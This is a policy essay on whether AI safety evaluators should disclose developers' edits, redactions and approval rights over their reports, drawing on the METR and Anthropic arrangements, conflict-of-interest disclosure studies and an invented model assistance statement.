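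Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would be its first embedded evaluator. Reuters reported that the two companies had not yet worked out what evaluators could see or how they would report their findings. The choice also raises a question about the AI Evaluator Forum's third condition, because Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership as a way to build a full evaluation business, which might well count as a significant commercial tie.

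METR's terms followed in October, along with the three tiers of access. Reuters reported that SecureBio, which is in the first tier and needs approval to publish, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It also reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review was finished.

That arrangement gives SecureBio an incentive to write a favourable review, because it knows Anthropic will read the review before deciding whether to give it greater access. Anthropic may have good reasons to start cautiously with an evaluator it doesn't know well, and it may judge SecureBio only on how it handles secrets. But greater access is valuable to an organisation whose work depends on it, and the evaluator forum would not let a developer pay more for a favourable result. The review should at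 least tell readers that Anthropic could approve it and that a decision on SecureBio's future access was pending.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's six embedded staff work apart from the rest of their organisation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. Anthropic is worried about leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. But Charnock and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. To protect against evaluators growing too close to a company, they would have staff who are not embedded review the findings from time to time. Under METR's arrangement, those staff could still read a redacted draft, but they could not judge whether the six had accepted a redaction too easily.

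According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators had also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams work, again to protect trade secrets. If a company does this, evaluators should say so in their reports, because they may ask fewer awkward questions when a company employee is watching.

OpenAI said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. It later told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

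Permission to disclose redactions is an improvement on the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, which treated the terms themselves as confidential. But evaluators still don't have to mention a redaction, and may stay silent to keep on good terms with the company. OpenAI's statement also covers only major redactions, so it would not apply to changes of tone or emphasis like those METR made to the Hugging Face report.

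Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish a company's confidential information without the company's permission. Such clauses are common in business, but in an AI evaluation, the facts a company most wants to keep secret are often those that show how risky a model is.

The table compares the main texts on the developer's influence over a report.

| Text | Who is bound | Rule on the developer's influence |
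|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded assessments (2026) | Nobody by law | Evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest |
| Brundage and colleagues | Nobody; a proposal | Developer may correct facts but not unduly influence conclusions |
| Charnock and colleagues | Nobody; a proposal | No approval right; evaluator explains whether redactions affect the conclusions |
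| Kalkar and colleagues | Nobody; a proposal | Developer responds after the findings are final; disputes go on a confidential record |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers; audits from 2028 | Auditor must be financially independent |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
| White House accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Auditor or evaluator must be independent |
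| Anthropic's terms for new evaluators | Evaluators in the first tier | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Anthropic and METR | No veto; METR may publicly question redactions |
| OpenAI's stated practice | OpenAI, by its own account | Evaluator may disclose major redactions |

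## Whether AI safety evaluations should disclose developers' help

AI evaluators mostly have no duty to tell readers how a developer changed a draft. Courts in the United States, Australia and Ontario also let lawyers help with expert reports without much disclosure, so evaluators could reasonably question a stricter standard. The main reason for one is that readers of AI evaluations lack the other safeguards those courts could rely on.

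Judges can rely on opposing lawyers' questions, which revealed the hidden drafting in Fox v. Makin and New Aim v Leung. A member of the public who doubts an AI evaluation can post a question under it, but the evaluator doesn't have to answer.

Most lawsuits also have a second expert, who works for the other side and has seen much of the same evidence. When METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, readers had no rival estimate based on the same data. If a developer talks an evaluator out of a correct finding, there may be nobody else who can reach that finding.

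Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill, and METR admitted that this need affected how hard it resisted redactions in the Frontier Risk Report. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the researcher Deb Raji named a lack of protection against retaliation as one of the barriers AI auditors face.

A duty to disclose would give evaluators a polite way to resist developers' requests. They could tell a developer that they would consider any change it requested but would have to report it, and the developer might then decide not to ask. The American scholars who opposed shielding experts' drafts from disclosure valued questions about drafts for the same reason.

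Disclosing a developer's help can help readers decide how sceptical to be of each evaluation. Readers can already guess that a developer would like its model to look safe, but if they were a little sceptical of every evaluation for that reason, they would be too sceptical of some and not sceptical enough of others.

### A hypothetical: how much a "low risk" verdict is worth

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 500 of 1,000 AI models pose a low risk and 500 a high risk, so a reader who knows nothing else about a model should put the chance that its risk is low at 50%. Evaluators rate 90% of the low-risk models "low risk". They also wrongly give that rating to 10% of the high-risk models if they can publish freely, but to 40% if the developer must approve the report, because some developers get evaluators to soften bad news.

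To find out how far to trust the verdict, a reader divides the correct "low risk" verdicts by all the "low risk" verdicts.

| Who must approve the report | Low-risk models called "low risk" | High-risk models called "low risk" | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the evaluator | 450 | 50 | 450 out of 500, or 90% |
| The developer | 450 | 200 | 450 out of 650, or 69% |
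| The developer for half the reports, but readers can't tell which half | 450 | 125 | 450 out of 575, or 78% |

The 78% in the last row is wrong for every individual report. Using it gives evaluators who publish freely too little credit and those who need approval to publish too much.

This can affect decisions. Suppose a hospital will use a model only if it is at least 75% sure that the risk is low. If reports don't disclose whether the developer had to approve them, the hospital will accept all 575 models with favourable verdicts, including 125 high-risk ones. If every report discloses this, the hospital will accept only the 250 models whose favourable verdicts didn't need the developer's approval, including 25 high-risk ones. It will also turn down 225 low-risk models because their developers kept an approval right, though developers could avoid this by giving up that right.

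The result depends heavily on the 40%, and nobody has measured the real figure. If approval raised the share of wrong verdicts only from 10% to 12%, a favourable report that needed approval would still be right 88% of the time, and disclosure would hardly matter. Disclosure also wouldn't matter to a hospital that was satisfied with 60% accuracy, or one that insisted on 95%.

Economics seems to have a similar problem. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) found that only 2% of the economists they surveyed thought their profession disclosed its conflicts of interest properly. They argue that this distrust also hurts independent researchers.

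### Whether developers would stop correcting mistakes

Developers' comments are often useful, because few outsiders know a model as well as the people who built it. If every comment were included in a public count, a cautious company might have its lawyers screen its comments or might send none, and the report would contain more mistakes.

Journals have faced a similar worry about publishing peer reviewers' comments. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) cites a survey of more than 1,400 economists in which 46% thought publishing comments would make reviewers less likely to criticise strongly, but 60% thought it would improve the overall quality of reviewing.

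Those were only predictions. In a randomised trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, editors asked some reviewers to reveal their names to the authors. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* reports that this had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, the reviewers' recommendations or the time they spent, but made reviewers significantly more likely to decline to review.

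A journal reviewer gains little from reviewing and can easily decline, but a developer has a lot to lose from an error that makes its model look dangerous, so it would probably keep correcting such errors even if its help were disclosed. It might stop pointing out errors in its own favour, but it already had little reason to point those out. Evaluators could also disclose only the number of factual corrections, which should embarrass nobody.

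Developers seem more likely to make their sensitive comments by phone, as lawyers in Ontario apparently did when they had to disclose written instructions. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover spoken comments, and evaluators would have to take notes.

### Boilerplate and secrets

Evaluators might also satisfy a disclosure rule with standard wording that includes no information about the specific report. METR used nearly the same note about OpenAI's approval in two reports seven months apart.

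There is some evidence that vague warnings don't work. Cain's Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States. They first saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a boilerplate warning that whoever provided the figure "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". The students' answers still followed the suggested figure.

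Other students were warned specifically that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and it made no significant difference either. That result counts against detailed disclosure, but if you know that someone wants you to overestimate a population, you still don't know what the population is. An evaluator could give readers more useful information by quoting the sentence it changed.

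A general instruction to disclose anything important would probably achieve little. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) found that many journals have policies on writing with AI, yet the share of articles that disclosed it had risen only from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43%. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found several papers whose authors disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests. It suggests that researchers often consider their own ties unimportant. Evaluators may also consider the edits they accepted unimportant, so a rule should require numbers and quotations, which they can't copy from their last report.

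Some of what a developer removes should stay secret. Even describing a redaction can be dangerous if it helps an attacker find a weakness. An evaluator can usually avoid this danger by stating only the number of redactions, the general reason for each and whether any affects the conclusions. If even the reasons would reveal too much, the evaluator could publish only the number and explain the rest to a regulator.

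### Whether readers would discount sound work

Disclosure may also make readers distrust good reports. The best-known evidence is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), in which 269 American internists (doctors who treat adults) each read three short summaries of drug trials. The trials were of three made-up drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and varied in rigour, for example in their size and how many patients dropped out. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and others named nobody.

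The doctors recognised the more rigorous trials and trusted them more. But when trials were equally rigorous, they trusted company-funded ones less. According to Barrios and colleagues, they were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial. Darrow (2012), in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*, notes that this worried the researchers because even large, well-designed trials lost credibility.

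The doctors may have been right. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a blog post on the website of NEJM, the journal that published the study, points out that nobody can fit every decision about a trial into a summary, or even a full article. A company may never publish an unfavourable study, or may compare its drug with a weak alternative. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* adds ghostwriting to the things readers can't see, but warns that readers can't tell from examples of bad behaviour how much to discount a study's findings.

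In other studies, doctors have paid less attention to funding. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing a company's funding did not change how reliable they thought a trial was. They were more critical of trials that reported positive results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the study was about funding, so some may have given the answers they thought a careful doctor should give.

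In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues avoided that problem by using real manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over three and a half years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. For each manuscript, some reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations and others didn't. Reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average rating of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. For manuscripts with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, a difference too small to rule out chance.

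In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who received the information remembered seeing it, and reviewers strongly believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers how to do this. A reviewer who learns that an author received a grant from a drug company might reject the paper, check the methods more closely or do nothing.

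These results suggest that readers may be as likely to ignore a disclosure as to overreact to it. That weakens the objection about sound work, but it also weakens the case for disclosure, because a disclosure that readers ignore won't improve their judgement.

### Approval rights and trust

The survey by Barrios and colleagues is more relevant to AI evaluation because it covered a company's right to review research that used its data. They described imaginary studies to economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults, asked these respondents how much they believed the results, and then revealed a possible conflict of interest. Trust fell by 52% if the company kept a right to review the results and rose by 12% if it had waived that right. The size of a payment mattered much less. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%.

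This is good evidence that people care about approval rights, and a developer that gives one up might gain some trust. But readers may care too much. Someone in the hypothetical who started at 78% and cut that by 52% would end up at about 38%, below the 50% they would have had without any report. A favourable verdict shouldn't normally make a model look more dangerous, so they could justify the lower figure only if they thought a developer's decision to keep the right was a bad sign in itself.

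The comparison is rough because people answered in words, which Barrios and colleagues converted into percentages. For example, they counted "seriously" lower trust as a fall of 50%. The survey also measured what people said about imaginary papers, and the reviewers at the *Annals* showed that people may behave differently with real ones.

A more detailed disclosure might prevent some of the overreaction. Readers who learn only that a company had a right of review have to guess how it used that right. They have less to guess if the evaluator adds that the company asked for four changes to the conclusions and got one.

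### Advisers who exaggerated more after disclosure

Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued this based on an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

Some of the 147 students acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Others, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about a metre away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Estimators and one group of advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate, while two other groups of advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large, bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

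The jars contained $18.16 on average.

| How advisers earned more | Their private estimate | Their suggestion | Estimators' guess | Estimators' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators became more suspicious, but not enough to offset the increase, and their errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount their suggestions, or may feel less guilty because they have given a warning.

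The experiment had a flaw, which Cain acknowledged. Students tended to underestimate how much the jars held, so an exaggerated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth, and the average guess in the last row is almost exactly right. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore then ran a second experiment, in which 261 people with much better information estimated the prices of local houses. The houses had sold for between about $175,000 and $200,000. Advisers who earned more for high guesses still exaggerated more when the incentive was disclosed, suggesting an average of $255,394 if the estimators knew about it and $236,137 if they didn't.

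Later experiments found that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias if advisers thought their job was to put clients first, and increase it if they thought self-interest was normal. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* found no change in how often people deceived or mistrusted each other. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more pessimistic. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious.

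### Disclosing a motive and disclosing a change

Most of these experiments were about conflicts of interest, which give a person a motive to mislead, whereas an assistance statement would disclose what a developer did to the text. None of the experiments tested such a statement on its own. The form in the *Annals* trial mentioned writing assistance, but in the same question as grants, travel and equipment, so the results don't show how reviewers would have reacted to writing assistance alone.

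Estimators in the coin experiment learned that their adviser wanted a high guess, but not that the adviser privately valued a jar at $17 while suggesting $24. If the note had given both figures, most estimators could have corrected for the exaggeration. An evaluator can give readers similar information by publishing a sentence as it read before and after the developer commented on it.

The effect on advisers could still occur in safety evaluations. A developer might ask for more changes because it expects readers to allow for them, and an evaluator might accept more because it plans to disclose them. But the advisers in the experiment were anonymous students with no reputation to protect. An evaluator that had to publish a long list of concessions would lose some of its reputation for independence, which would give it a reason to accept fewer changes.

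Evidence about help from AI is more relevant to drafting. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes a 2023 experiment in which 402 Americans judged researchers who had delegated part of their work. They trusted a researcher who used a language model less than one who used a PhD student, and expected the work to be less accurate. The paper suggests that disclosing only the use of AI invites this reaction, because readers can't tell how the researcher checked the output. An evaluator who discloses a developer's change should therefore also explain how it checked the developer's reasons.

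A disclosure statement may affect the people who write it even if readers skip it. John and colleagues suggest that researchers who know they must disclose a conflict might avoid it or tone down their recommendations. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, likewise concludes that a disclosure's success depends critically on how it changes advisers' behaviour. For AI evaluations, the most useful effect of disclosure might be to deter developers from making some requests.

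### A model assistance statement

Suppose an evaluator called Harbour has tested Tern, a model made by a company called Alder, to find out whether it could help people break into computer networks. All three are invented. Harbour could put this statement on the first page of its report:

> Harbour chose the tests and wrote this report. Alder gave us the model, Tern, and its own records of past misuse, which we could not check. At Alder's request, we did not test how its own staff use Tern. Alder read one full draft between 3 and 10 March and discussed it with us in two calls. It could not block the report, but it could make us remove trade secrets and security details. It made 31 comments, including those from the calls. We accepted 24 and refused seven. Sixteen comments were about facts, and we accepted 14 of them after checking them against our test records. Nine of the 14 made Tern look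 safer, one made it look more dangerous, and four did neither. Six comments were about wording. We accepted five, none of which changed the strength of a claim. Five comments asked for redactions, and we accepted four. One removed the attack instructions behind section 5, so readers cannot repeat that test. None of the four affects our conclusions. We refused the fifth because it covered an unfavourable result that contained no trade secrets or security details. Four comments were about our conclusions, and we accepted one. In the draft, we wrote that Tern "would probably" enable a beginner to break into a small company's network. We now write "might", because Alder showed us that two of our six successful break-ins relied on passwords we had left in the test by mistake. We refused to call the overall risk "minimal", to delete the warning in section 6, or to describe Alder's safeguards as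 "strong".

The last paragraph is the most useful because it lets readers disagree. Someone might reasonably think that four successful break-ins still justify "would probably". The figures on factual corrections show that Alder mostly pointed out errors that made its model look bad, so errors that made it look good may remain.

Harbour also has to classify comments honestly. A change like adding "almost always" to Lindy Chen's report could easily pass as a wording edit, so Harbour should count any edit that makes a claim stronger or weaker as a change to the conclusions.

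The table compares this statement with lower and higher levels of disclosure.

| What Harbour discloses | What readers learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tern "might" help a beginner | Whether Alder saw the report before they did |
| "Alder commented on a draft" | Alder had a chance to influence the text | Whether it corrected dates or weakened the verdict |
| The statement above | The main change, the reason for it, and how often Harbour refused | Whether Harbour counted and classified the comments correctly |
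| All drafts and correspondence | The exact wording of every written comment and every change | What people said in the calls, unless someone took notes, and what Harbour left out of its first draft |

An evaluator may leave something out because it expects an objection, and no level of disclosure reliably reveals this. Harbour could admit to it, as METR did about criticisms it dropped, but if Harbour said nothing, nobody could prove the omission.

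### A public log or a deposit with a regulator

Harbour could also publish a log of all 31 comments, with its reply to each and the text before and after any changes. Readers could then check how it classified them. A journalist could compare logs from several evaluators and see which developers ask for the most changes.

But a full log would be tedious to read, and most of it would concern small errors. Alder's staff would be writing every comment for the public, so they might be less frank about uncertain points. The log would also have to omit comments that mentioned secrets, which might be the most important ones. A log limited to the four comments on conclusions would avoid most of these problems and fit on a page.

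Alternatively, Harbour could publish only the statement and deposit its drafts, notes and correspondence with a regulator. The regulator could also see the secret passages and tell whether Harbour had reworded a finding after a comment.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could do this job, although they don't suggest using it for drafts. It would be an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

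A deposit would require the public to trust the regulator instead of the evaluator, and the regulator would need staff who understood the tests. Keeping another copy of secret material would also increase the risk of theft.

Some people would rather remove the developer's influence than describe it. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter*, Barrios and colleagues want journals to make researchers publish their agreements with data providers, and to reject papers if a provider can review them for anything beyond confidentiality. A similar rule for AI evaluations would end developers' approval rights, which disclosure alone can't do. Developers could still make factual corrections and redactions, so readers would still need to know about those.

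If a regulator compared a few randomly chosen statements with the deposited drafts each year, evaluators would have a good reason to count honestly, and the regulator wouldn't have to read every deposit. The scientists on Intertek's glyphosate panel could deny that Monsanto had reviewed their manuscripts because their journal had no drafts or emails to check.
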